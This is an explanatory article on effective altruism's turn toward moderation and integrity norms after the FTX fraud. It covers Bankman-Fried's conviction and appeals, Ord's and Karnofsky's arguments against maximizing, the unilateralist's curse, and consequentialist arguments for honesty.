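# Effective altruism's turn toward moderation and integrity norms after 2022

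## Effective altruism, FTX and the collapse of November 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a body of ideas about using evidence and reason to do as much good as possible with one's money and time. It took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s and has since supplied much of the early money and many of the people for research on the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2022 the movement's best-known donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, lost his fortune when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Since the collapse, people inside and outside the movement have argued over how far to pursue a single measure of good, what honesty requires of people who judge actions by their results, whom to trust, and how to run the organizations that represent EA.

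The idea behind effective altruism dates to 1972, when the Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in distant countries, because distance makes no moral difference. An AFP explainer dates the movement's first institutions to 2007, when Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which analyzes how much charities achieve. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate at least 10 percent of their income. Charity evaluators at the time looked mostly at overheads and executive pay, while GiveWell and its allies wanted to know how much good a charity did, which is much harder to determine.

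EA's three main causes today are global poverty, the treatment of animals on factory farms, and global catastrophic risk, meaning threats on the scale of a pandemic or worse. Concern about AI, which falls under the last of these, came from two sources. One was longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now, which MacAskill and other philosophers in the movement developed. The other was rationalism, a neighboring online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The two communities share many members. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has for many years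 received much more money.

### Expected value and consequences

Much EA reasoning uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a donor can pay for either a clinic that will certainly save 10 lives or a research project with a 5 percent chance of saving 400 lives and a 95 percent chance of saving none. The clinic's expected value is 10 lives, and the project's is 0.05 × 400, or 20 lives. A donor who considers only expected value will choose the project, even though it will most likely save no one.

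The same multiplication explains much of AI's appeal as a cause. Work that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, and far more if future generations are also counted. But it is hard to see how anyone could know that the figure is one in a million rather than zero.

Consequentialism is the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. EA does not require it. Someone who thinks lying is wrong regardless of its results can still want her donations to do as much good as possible, and Singer's drowning child thought experiment moves many people who are not consequentialists. But the view is common in the movement, and comparing outcomes in numbers comes naturally to those who hold it.

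A naive consequentialist judges an act only by its foreseeable direct results. Suppose a bookkeeper could quietly move $50,000 from a rich employer to a malaria charity. By naive reasoning she should, because the employer would hardly notice and some children would live. This leaves out the chance that somebody finds out, the chance that she has overrated the charity, the trouble the charity would have if it had to return the money, and the harm to everybody who relies on bookkeepers being honest. Once she considers those, she may well conclude that she shouldn't take the money, as an ordinary honest person would have assumed from the start.

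### Earning to give

One of the movement's early and most distinctive pieces of advice was "earning to give", which meant taking a highly paid job in order to donate a large part of the salary. A graduate who works for a charity does one person's work, and the charity would probably have found someone nearly as good. The same graduate could instead join a trading firm, give away half of a very large salary, and pay for several people whom the charity could not otherwise have hired. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that MacAskill co-founded, did the most to spread the idea, though it later recommended it to fewer people.

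Bankman-Fried heard the argument from MacAskill while he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and then joined the trading firm Jane Street. In 2017 he founded a crypto trading firm, Alameda Research, and two years later he founded FTX. He said that he had gone into finance to make a fortune he could give away, and for some years he seemed to show that this could work. FTX was worth $32 billion at its peak, according to Delouya (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*. His own wealth before the bankruptcy was an estimated $24 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. He testified before Congress, advertised during the Super Bowl and became one of the largest donors to Democratic campaigns. In 2021 he also put $500 million into Anthropic, then a little-known AI company. He was rich enough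 to fund an entire field, whereas earlier advocates of earning to give had talked about bankers who funded a few salaries.

### The organizations and their ties to FTX

Five bodies come up again and again in the arguments that followed.

| Organization | What it did | Tie to FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures (EV) | A pair of charities, one in the UK and one in the US, that legally housed about a dozen EA projects | Received money from the FTX Foundation, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic arm; two EV trustees held positions there |
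| Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) | Runs the movement's conferences, its online forum and a community health team; in 2022 it was a project within EV | Shared EV's legal exposure; Bankman-Fried had worked for it briefly in 2017 |
| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice; also a project within EV in 2022 | Had promoted earning to give and featured Bankman-Fried as an example of it |
| Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since late 2025) | Makes grants, mainly with the money of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | Drew its money from elsewhere, but became the main large funder left once FTX failed |
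| Future Fund | Made grants for the FTX Foundation in 2022, many of them for AI safety | Belonged to the FTX Foundation and depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune |

The closest connection was through two trustees of EV who also had roles at one of the charity's donors, the FTX Foundation. Nick Beckstead was the foundation's chief executive, and MacAskill was an adviser to it. After the collapse, both recused themselves from EV's decisions about FTX.

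EV's legal form also put projects that had never dealt with FTX at risk. EV began in 2011, under the name Centre for Effective Altruism, as an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, and then took in more projects. (Today's CEA is a later project that took over the name.) Each project had its own staff and reputation but no separate legal existence, so a claim against EV threatened all of them. Both EV charities eventually settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate.

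### From bankruptcy to the Supreme Court

FTX's customers deposited money on the promise that it would be safe. According to prosecutors, Bankman-Fried secretly moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda, which spent it on risky investments, political donations and real estate. Outsiders could not see this as long as most customers left their deposits in place. In early November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money, exposing a shortfall of about $8 billion. FTX and Alameda filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and Bankman-Fried gave up control. The Future Fund's staff resigned the same week.

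Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, accepted a plea deal in December 2022. Two other senior colleagues, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, also pleaded guilty, and all three testified against Bankman-Fried. According to MEAWW's *Where is Caroline Ellison now?*, Ellison told the jury that he had instructed her to use FTX customers' money to cover Alameda's debts. She received a two-year sentence, entered prison in November 2024 and came out in January 2026. She now works for Manifund, a nonprofit that distributes grants.

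On 2 November 2023 a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven charges, two of fraud and five of conspiracy. He had admitted to mistakes in running FTX but denied stealing anything. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit more than $11 billion. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and said Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

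He argued on appeal that FTX was short of cash but not of assets, that it could have paid everyone given time, and that the trial judge had wrongly stopped him from showing the jury as much. This claim is weaker than it sounds, though later events give some support to part of it. By March 2026 most customers had received all or nearly all of what the estate owed them, according to Dagens PS in *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*. But the estate valued their claims in dollars as of the day FTX failed, so they missed the later rise in crypto prices. The Anthropic shares, which the estate sold in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, rose even more. In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to list on the stock market, press estimates of what the same stake would have been worth reached $35 billion or more.

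A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in New York unanimously rejected the argument on 12 June 2026. The judges relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which a person can commit wire fraud by using a material lie to obtain a victim's money, even without intending to leave the victim poorer. The panel held that the fraud on FTX's customers was complete once their deposits went to Alameda, however sincerely Bankman-Fried expected to repay them, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). Kaplan had made the same point by saying that a thief who takes his loot to Las Vegas and wins is still a thief. By this reasoning, taking the deposits would have been fraud even if the bet had a very high expected value.

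On 10 September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to review his fraud conviction, according to Varona's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (2026). He asks the justices when, if ever, a court may admit evidence about victims' losses in a case where the law treats those losses as irrelevant. He complains that prosecutors could suggest to the jury that customers had lost a great deal, while he could not show that there was enough to repay them. He also argues that the forfeiture violates the constitutional ban on excessive fines, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026).

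He has also asked President Trump for a "pardon after completion of sentence". Delouya explains that this would leave the conviction in place but restore rights such as voting and jury service once he had served his term. Trump had already said in January 2026 that he would not pardon him, and in July the Senate unanimously passed a resolution against clemency, as Keely reported in *Senate Unanimously Opposes SBF's Quest For Clemency* (2026). In late November 2026 both the petition and the clemency request were still pending. Unless his sentence changes, Bankman-Fried is expected to leave prison no earlier than December 2044, even with time off for good conduct.

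### The fraud, the ideas and the institutions

It helps to judge the crime at FTX, the ideas of effective altruism, and the conduct of EA charities separately, because each involves a different kind of evidence and someone can reasonably judge one harshly and another mildly. Much of the later debate treats them as a single scandal, with people either for or against EA.

Bankman-Fried's crime is far better documented than his motive. The courts did not have to decide whether he acted for charity, for himself, or for some mixture that he may not have sorted out either. *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, in The Spokesman-Review, reports Kaplan's view at sentencing that Bankman-Fried knew he was doing wrong but "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught." Kaplan's remark describes him as weighing the odds but leaves open what he hoped to gain.

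No verdict could settle whether EA's ideas contributed to Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud. Bernie Madoff, to whom the press quickly compared him, ran a vast Ponzi scheme that was not inspired by moral philosophy, so the fraud alone is weak evidence against EA's ideas. But a habit of multiplying large stakes by small probabilities could plausibly make it easier for some people to justify gambling with other people's money, and some in the movement had warned about the dangers of maximizing before FTX fell. One can also think that expected value is a sensible way to choose between two charities but a terrible way to decide whether to keep a promise.

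EV commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate, and Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. EV could still have been careless about its donor, and it is fair to ask whether its trustees should have held posts at a foundation that was giving it money. It is also fair to ask whether an organization with about a dozen projects and, in mid-2022, a single in-house lawyer was prepared to lose a major funder, even an honest one.

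## The case against maximizing, before and after the collapse

Maximizing means picking one measure of good and choosing whatever scores highest on it, without letting any other value limit the choice. Moderation means deliberately limiting how far one pursues a goal, so that other values and ordinary rules still count. A moderate donor may use expected value to choose between two charities, but not to decide whether to empty her children's college fund or steal from her employer.

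Moderation is easy to confuse with caution, a reluctance to risk bad outcomes. A woman who gives a tenth of her salary to a vaccine project that will probably fail is still being moderate, because the other nine tenths go to the rest of her life. A hospital manager who cuts waiting times by safe, proven methods but lets everything else in the hospital decline is cautious but not moderate.

Moderation also doesn't have to mean doing less good. It means accepting a lower score on the chosen measure, and whether that is a loss depends on what the measure leaves out. Even if it leaves nothing out, the loss may be small. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, the philosopher Toby Ord gave the example of someone who can save 1, 99 or 100 lives. A strict maximizer thinks only saving 100 is right. Ord thinks saving just 1 would be badly wrong, but saving 99 is nearly as good as saving 100.

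### The argument and its premises

The case against maximizing starts from the claim that nobody can fully define the good or measure it. People disagree about whether only happiness matters for its own sake or whether freedom, fairness and achievement do too. Those who settle on happiness have no instrument to measure it. Health economists count years of healthy life instead, which works well for comparing treatments but leaves out most of the other things people value.

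The second premise is that pushing hard to improve an incomplete measure harms whatever it omits, though gentle pressure usually does no harm. Ord's example is a government target for hospital waiting times. At first the target works, because staff can find ways to cut delays without harming patients. Once they have used those up, they can cut waiting times further only by rushing patients, and the quality of care falls.

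The conclusion is that people should limit how far they push any one measure. But this only follows if stopping short sacrifices little of the benefit. If the last stretch of effort brought most of it, a sensible person might accept the damage from pushing that far. Defenders of moderation reply that returns usually diminish, so the last stretch brings the least.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, argued against maximizing shortly before FTX failed. His essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* appeared on the movement's online forum on 2 September 2022, according to the notes for *Can effective altruism be redeemed?*, a later Vox podcast interview with him. Karnofsky held that maximizing is central to effective altruism and is dangerous for people who can't be sure what they should maximize. He thought the movement had mostly escaped the danger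 because its members often didn't maximize in practice.

### A dispute in September 2022

Two weeks later, David Manheim (2022) disagreed with both halves of this in *"Doing Good Best" isn't the EA ideal*, posted on the same forum. He began with MacAskill's definition of effective altruism, which has two parts. The first is to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and the second is to use the findings to try to improve the world. Only the first part mentions maximizing, and it applies to the money and time that someone has set aside for doing good, not to everything they have.

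Manheim also thought that maximizing was already doing damage. Advice to find the single best career pushed people toward the same few jobs, most of which required elite credentials, and made everyone else feel that they didn't belong. Even someone who cared only about AI risk had reason to regret this, he argued, because the field was short of writers, graphic designers and historians. Some people who would have become computer science professors had presumably chosen to earn to give in 2014 instead. He thought it was far too early to optimize in a field where nobody yet knew which approaches would work. He wanted giving to become more like exercise or saving for retirement, which many people do but few try to maximize.

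Manheim didn't count the careers that had gone wrong in this way, so it is hard to say how much damage there was. One reader replied that a movement with too few writers and too many would-be AI researchers is simply maximizing badly, and Manheim's examples don't rule that out.

Bankman-Fried had taken the opposite view in March, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. He told the economist Tyler Cowen he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian, for whom only total happiness counts, should be neutral about risks to the welfare of society. Cowen then proposed a repeated game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth and a 49 percent chance of losing everything. Assuming that a second Earth would double the value, Bankman-Fried defended continuing to play because it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence."

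He was defending a bet that multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, each round, so someone who looks only at expected value will always play again. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22 Earths, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51¹⁰, or roughly 1 in 840. The entire average comes from the rare case in which the player wins every round and has 1,024 Earths.

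Judge Kaplan gave some weight to Bankman-Fried's answer to the thought experiment, though such an answer is weak evidence of how someone runs a company. At sentencing, he described Bankman-Fried as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on earth. Cowen (2024) reprinted the remark beside the original exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Ord was less sure that philosophy explained much. He told 80,000 Hours that FTX's bets seemed bad even by a utilitarian's standards, with a negative expected value, and that pride, shame and error might account for them.

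### Second thoughts after the collapse

Karnofsky returned to his essay in a forum comment after FTX failed. He had grown more worried that effective altruism would attract people who maximize in dangerous ways and encourage them to do it. He wrote that he would leave most of the essay as it was but make the section on avoiding the pitfalls quite different and less reassuring.

He said he wasn't sure what to do about the problem. He suggested that the movement could get better at identifying people likely to do harm and warning others about them. Someone could also write a detailed case against what he called "hard-core utilitarianism", which he hoped to do himself but couldn't promise soon. He didn't think effective altruists would change what they care about just because someone told them to; they would need a convincing argument.

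In the same comment he said that, before the collapse, he had been coming to think Open Philanthropy should be less cautious and quicker to trust its own intuitions, partly because people around FTX seemed to be succeeding that way. This didn't contradict his essay, since caution and moderation are different things, but it suggests how hard it was in 2022 for even a worried observer to resist the example of bold people who seemed to be winning.

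In the January 2023 Vox interview, Karnofsky described what a moderate effective altruist might look like. He said someone with an ordinary job, ordinary hours and plenty of other things she cares about can do a huge amount of good without building her whole identity around the movement.

### The last 1 percent

Ord made the fullest case for moderation after the collapse. He first presented it in February 2023, in the opening talk at a large effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. The text appeared that March in *Reflecting on the Last Year* (Ord 2023), and he went over the argument again in his 80,000 Hours interview in June.

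Ord's main addition was an explanation of why the damage from maximizing comes at the end. Someone who wants to raise one measure sensibly begins with the methods that achieve a lot and sacrifice little. The methods she leaves until last achieve very little, and some of them would wreck everything else she values. Ord's example is someone who takes up running. For a while she gets faster, fitter and happier. But to reach her fastest possible time, she may have to give up her relationships, her career and any effort to help other people.

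For example, suppose that two values, x and y, trade off along the curve x² + y² = 1, so that 1 is the most anyone can have of either. Someone who cares only about x will choose x = 1, which leaves y = 0. If she settles for x = 0.99 instead, y rises to √(1 − 0.99²), or about 0.14, so giving up 1 percent of x gains her about 14 percent of the greatest possible y. Giving up 10 percent of x would gain her about 44 percent. The trade is much worse in the middle of the curve, where going from x = 0.50 to x = 0.49 raises y by only about 0.006.

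The result depends on the shape of the curve. If x and y traded off along the straight line x + y = 1, giving up 1 percent of x would gain only 1 percent of y, wherever she started. Ord has good reason to expect something more like the curve, because people tend to take the options that require the least sacrifice first. But he supports it with examples like the runner and the hospital, and offers no measurements of how charitable goals trade off against each other.

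Ord's first reason for a committed utilitarian to care about y is that she might be wrong about utilitarianism. He thinks people should spread their confidence over several moral theories, and he trusts utilitarianism least where it recommends something nearly everybody finds appalling. Suppose someone could save 1,000,001 people by killing a million. A utilitarian might count this as a gain of one life, but on almost any other theory it is a monstrous crime. Someone who gives those other theories even a modest chance of being right would be risking a terrible wrong for a small gain.

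Ord has a second answer for people who have no such doubts. They still have to work with others who hold different values, and pursuing the last small gain for their own goal is likely to do a lot of harm to what those others value. Ord has written about "moral trade", in which people with different moral views each give something up and both come out ahead. Two friends who are about to donate $1,000 each to opposite sides of the abortion debate could agree to send the $2,000 to a charity they both like. But neither can be certain that the other wasn't going to support that charity anyway, and strangers often don't have the trust that lets friends accept that risk.

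### When many people judge alone

A movement also has to worry about how many people are making these judgments. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) studied cases in which any member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. If each member relies on her own estimate of whether the action would do good, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do the damage. He released a couple of dozen at most in 1859 and reportedly thought they could do little harm.

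If N people each have an independent probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For 20 people who each have a 5 percent chance of getting it wrong, the chance that all of them get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. There is therefore about a 64 percent chance that somebody goes ahead, even if nobody in the group is selfish or unusually foolish.

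The members of a close-knit movement probably don't err independently, because they read the same books and ask the same friends for advice. If all 20 always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful act would drop to 5 percent, but none of them would object to it. Real groups fall between making fully independent mistakes and making identical ones.

One remedy is for everybody to demand a wider margin before acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that margin for a simple model in which the true values of possible projects and people's errors in estimating them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, she should go ahead whenever her estimate is above 0, but if four people can, each should wait for an estimate of at least 1. People can also share their evidence or defer to the group. An ordinary rule, such as a rule against lying,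 also reduces the risk by making people much less likely to act on a mistaken calculation. If the rule cut each person's chance of error from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance that at least one of the 20 acts would fall from 64 percent to 18 percent.

None of this favors caution in general, because the same formula gives the chance that someone wrongly blocks a good project when any one person can block it.

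### Is moderation just better maximizing?

A maximizer can accept nearly all of this and say that it only shows how to maximize properly. If y matters, she should include it in her measure. Suppose she gives y a tenth of the weight of x in the example above, and so maximizes x + 0.1y. The best point on the curve is then about x = 0.995 and y = 0.10, which is short of the extreme. Bostrom and colleagues likewise found their wider margins by asking which rule would produce the best results for the group. Manheim's reader also had a point that if too many people crowd into a few careers, the movement needs to allocate them better.

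In theory this objection mostly succeeds. Ord notes that a utilitarian can adopt whatever way of making decisions leads to the most happiness, even if it involves very little calculation. But to add y to the formula, the maximizer needs to know that y exists and roughly how much it is worth. The values in most danger are the ones she hasn't thought of or has rated too low, and adding y doesn't protect those. Someone who has settled on limits beforehand can also refuse when a calculation seems to favor something drastic, without first having to find the error in it.

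### Does it excuse complacency?

Another worry is that people will use moderation as an excuse to stop trying. This is a serious problem when choosing a charity, at least, because the best options can be many times better than the merely good ones. In the interview, Ord describes a dataset of 108 ways to improve health in poor countries. The middle one cost about $300 for each year of healthy life. Some were ten times as cost-effective, and some a hundred times. The case for moderation was about giving up the last 1 percent of impact, but a donor who stops at the middle option because it seems good enough may be giving up 90 or even 99 percent.

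The reader who challenged Manheim thought that people would find the very best charities only if they insisted on looking for the best, and he couldn't imagine anyone ending malaria, or preventing a disaster with AI, by treating it like a retirement account. Manheim answered that he supported searching, within limits. He said that spending 1 percent of the movement's donations on exploring new causes was obviously worthwhile and 10 percent was justifiable, but 50 percent was not even reasonable. Those figures were rough judgments, but they show that he wasn't asking anyone to settle for the first decent charity they found.

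Ord advises striving for excellence rather than perfection, which means looking hard when one option might be ten times better than another and relaxing when the difference is a percent or two. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, suggested replacing "doing the most good" with "do most of the good that you can". Ord liked the idea but thought the marketing needed work. Taken literally, the slogan would also let someone stop at 51 percent, leaving almost half the good they could do undone. It seems better to limit what people will sacrifice or whom they will harm for a cause, and to leave them free to compare charities as carefully as they like.

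### Did the warnings change anything?

Karnofsky published his essay ten weeks before FTX went bankrupt, and Manheim his reply eight weeks before. The fraud was already well under way, so it would be unfair to blame either of them for failing to prevent it. But people in the movement had less excuse for missing what Bankman-Fried had said in public. 80,000 Hours had featured him on its podcast and called his high-risk approach to philanthropy "totally rational", in a passage that *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* repeats and then qualifies. The argument was that someone who plans to spend the money on himself should take a certain $1 billion over a gamble with a 90 percent chance of nothing and an expected value of $1.5 billion. Someone who plans to give the money away can always find more people to help, and so should take the gamble because its expected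 value is higher.

That reasoning makes sense for a small donor. It is much weaker for someone who supplies a large share of a movement's money, because the best projects are funded first and each further dollar does less. Ord made this point in 2023, when he said that risking the movement's whole future for somewhat more money had seemed crazy to him. 80,000 Hours withdrew its praise of Bankman-Fried on 17 November 2022, six days after the bankruptcy.

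Wiblin doubted that repeating the warnings more often would have helped. He said most people who hear an appeal to behave with integrity already mean to, and the 1 percent or so most inclined to do something terrible ignore it. Ord agreed that this was a big challenge, but he thought clear norms could still be useful to everybody else. They could refuse, on much weaker evidence than a court would require, to work for such a person, promote him or give him power. That depends on people acting on their doubts about a colleague, even a rich and generous one. Ord said he had always been a little uneasy about what he heard of Bankman-Fried, and took him for someone who would cut corners, though not for someone who would rob people of their savings.

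## Integrity as a rule for people who reason from consequences

An integrity norm is a rule to be honest, keep promises and obey basic moral limits, even when a calculation favors doing otherwise. Almost anyone will be honest when it benefits them, so the norm only matters when someone seems to have a good reason to lie.

The law covers only part of integrity. A charity can legally send its donors three favorable studies and leave out the four that found no effect, but doing so misleads them. A protester who openly blocks a road and accepts the fine breaks the law without deceiving anyone. Integrity also differs from good public relations, which depends on what people find out. A press officer may best protect her employer's image by withholding something that honesty requires her to disclose. Integrity differs from moderation too. A researcher who never lies may work eighty hours a week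 and give away nearly everything she earns, while a colleague who gives a tenth of his income and goes home at five pads his expenses.

Hoffman observed in *Taking integrity literally* that simple reasoning about consequences often seems to recommend tricking people for the greater good. A consequentialist therefore needs a further argument for a rule of integrity, unlike someone who thinks lying is simply wrong. Effective altruists had several such arguments to draw on long before FTX failed.

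### A biased judge

In his 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky suggested that humans evolved to believe sincerely that they are serving their group while doing things that benefit themselves. A revolutionary may sincerely condemn a corrupt ruler and still become just as corrupt once he takes over. If people are like this, someone's feeling that she ought to seize power for everyone's good is poor evidence that she should. Yudkowsky called this running on "corrupted hardware" and proposed a rule against cheating to gain power, even when it seems that doing so would benefit the tribe.

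An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the bias could matter. Suppose that only 1 in 100 of the frauds someone is tempted to commit for charity would do more good than harm. She recognizes 90 percent of the good ones, but also mistakes 20 percent of the bad ones for good. Out of 10,000 tempting frauds, she approves 90 of the 100 good ones and 1,980 of the 9,900 bad ones. When she thinks a fraud is justified, she is right only 90 times in 2,070, or about 4 percent of the time. She should refuse every time, unless the average good fraud does more than 22 times as much good as the average bad one does harm.

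Yudkowsky still regarded himself as a consequentialist, but one who considers the consequences of his own habits of thought. He didn't think the rules were sacred. He imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others. They would need a rule telling them to be more selfish, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also thought that a well-designed AI without the human bias might rightly kill one person to save five, though he expected it to find a better option. Fourteen years before FTX collapsed, he wrote that he didn't go around "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects."

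### Acting as if everyone knew

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a different route in his 2016 essay *Integrity for consequentialists*. He tries to choose the action that would have the best consequences if choosing it caused everyone to know that he is the kind of person who makes that choice. Suppose a friend has told him a secret and he sees some benefit in passing it on. If she had known that he would do so, she probably wouldn't have told him. Christiano counts the loss of her confidence as a reason not to pass it on, even though she has already confided in him. He had sketched a more abstract version in *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (2013), which proposed doing whatever would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it.

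A decision can't change what people believed beforehand. But people judge Christiano by their past dealings with him, his reputation, their experience of similar people, and his tone and manner. He argues that each of these gives him some reason to be trustworthy, and that together they have roughly the same effect as pretending that his decisions could change those earlier beliefs.

Christiano also argues that a lower chance of being caught doesn't reduce the expected penalty for behaving badly. Suppose Alice has either a 50 percent or a 5 percent chance of noticing that Bob has behaved badly. Christiano expects her to react about ten times as strongly if she catches him in the second case, partly because she has so few chances to see how he acts when he thinks nobody is looking. Bob's expected penalty is then the same in both cases, since 0.5 × 1 and 0.05 × 10 both equal 0.5. The factor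 of ten is a guess, and one reader doubted that people consider the chance of detection at all when they judge a liar. Still, it seems plausible that many people would think worse of a bookkeeper who stole only when the auditors were away.

Another reader objected that people trust those who follow ordinary standards of honesty, and don't care about anyone's private theory of it. Christiano roughly agreed, as long as "ordinary standards" was taken broadly. His own version was looser than the norm defined above. He said he would probably lie if refusing to answer would itself give away a secret, and he treated a promise as a consideration to weigh rather than a fixed rule. A third reader suggested that instead of lying, one could also decline some harmless questions, so that nobody could learn anything from a refusal.

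Six years later, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed the essay but had grown more sympathetic to moral intuitions that don't depend on consequences. He thought his earlier attempts to justify everything by consequences had involved "some motivated cognition and philosophical error." He still tried to behave with integrity in a straightforward way, and thought the case for doing so was unusually robust.

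### Losses that fall on other people

Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt (2017) argued that inconsiderate behavior, including dishonesty, can harm a person's reputation, trust within their community, the community's reputation among outsiders, and trust in society at large. They suspected that effective altruists should be much more honest than ordinary morality requires, for instance by volunteering the main arguments against their own views.

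They also thought that this movement had more to lose than most. People already suspect consequentialists of being callous and ready to break rules. If effective altruists confirmed the suspicion, they might permanently damage the idea of judging charity by its outcomes. The movement was in some ways a test of how consequentialism works in practice, and they thought the result might persuade people more than philosophers' arguments for it.

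Suppose a charity can raise $1 million by making a false claim about its results. There is a 5 percent chance that someone will expose the lie, which would cost the charity and others like it $20 million of the $50 million they raise together. The expected loss is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million, which equals the gain. If the chance of exposure is really 10 percent, the expected loss doubles to $2 million.

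Most of this loss falls on other charities. If the charity that lies normally receives $2 million of the $50 million, it bears only 4 percent of the loss. At a 5 percent chance of exposure, its expected loss is $40,000, against a gain of $1 million. A director who thinks only of her own charity will conclude that the lie is worthwhile. For sharing out credit, 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* recommends evaluating people whose choices are closely linked as a single agent. Treating the charities this way would also show the full cost of the lie.

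Even a director who counts everyone's losses has to estimate the chance of exposure, and wanting the money can bias her estimate. If she persuades herself that the chance is 2 percent, the expected loss drops to $400,000 and the lie appears to produce a net gain of $600,000. Other directors may be making the same calculation, and the more of them who lie, the more likely it is that someone gets caught.

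Christiano's test avoids most of this arithmetic. If donors knew that the charity would lie whenever the risk was low enough, they wouldn't believe the claim, so it would raise little or nothing. The calculation also leaves out the deceived donors, who might otherwise have given their $1 million to something better.

### What the movement had already written

Integrity was one of five guiding principles in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?*, published by mid-2017. Singer, Ord, Karnofsky, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can endorsed the principles. Supporters pledged to "strive to be honest and trustworthy" because trust, cooperation and accurate information are essential to doing good, which is a consequentialist reason. In the same passage, the Centre asked them to value the movement's reputation, which is closer to public relations.

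*Definition of EA* (2018) distinguished effective altruism from consequentialism. One difference is that effective altruism, as the paper defines it, does not claim that anyone may violate side constraints for the greater good. Side constraints are limits on what someone may do to other people, however much good would result. The paper listed integrity among the values the community champions, but did not include it in the definition.

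MacAskill came back to the subject in *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism, published in August 2022. He warned that naive calculations in favor of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice, and said that people trying to improve the world should still respect limits such as not harming others.

Career advice had already become stricter too. In 2014 MacAskill argued that large enough donations might justify taking a controversial job, because someone else would probably do the job otherwise, while the donations could make a big difference. By 2017, 80,000 Hours was advising people to avoid careers that do significant direct harm, even if their donations seemed to outweigh it, because such harm can be hidden or hard to measure. The stricter advice would have done little to stop Bankman-Fried, since the problem was what he did with the deposits, and running a cryptocurrency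 exchange was a legal business that many people admired.

So the movement had discussed integrity, but it is harder to tell whether its members took much notice. Schubert and Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2017 that effective altruists had looked carefully at the indirect effects of different causes but much less often at those of their own behavior, and that this might have led them to neglect such effects in practice.

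### November 2022

The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In their resignation letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues said they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that funded the grants (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). They also raised the possibility that FTX's leaders had been deceptive or dishonest, which they couldn't yet confirm.

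That evening someone posted *We must be very clear: fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable* on the movement's forum. It linked to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay and became one of the most popular responses to the crisis.

MacAskill posted his own statement on Twitter and reposted it on the forum the next day. He thought it more likely than not that FTX's leaders had used customer deposits to bail out Alameda, and promised to apologize if new information cleared them. He said that if they had committed fraud, they had completely abandoned the movement's principles. He also said effective altruists should strongly oppose the idea that the ends justify the means, and that anybody who thinks they are the exception is fooling themselves. He cited his own book, Ord's *The Precipice*, Karnofsky's essay on maximization and CEA's guiding principles to show that this position wasn't new.

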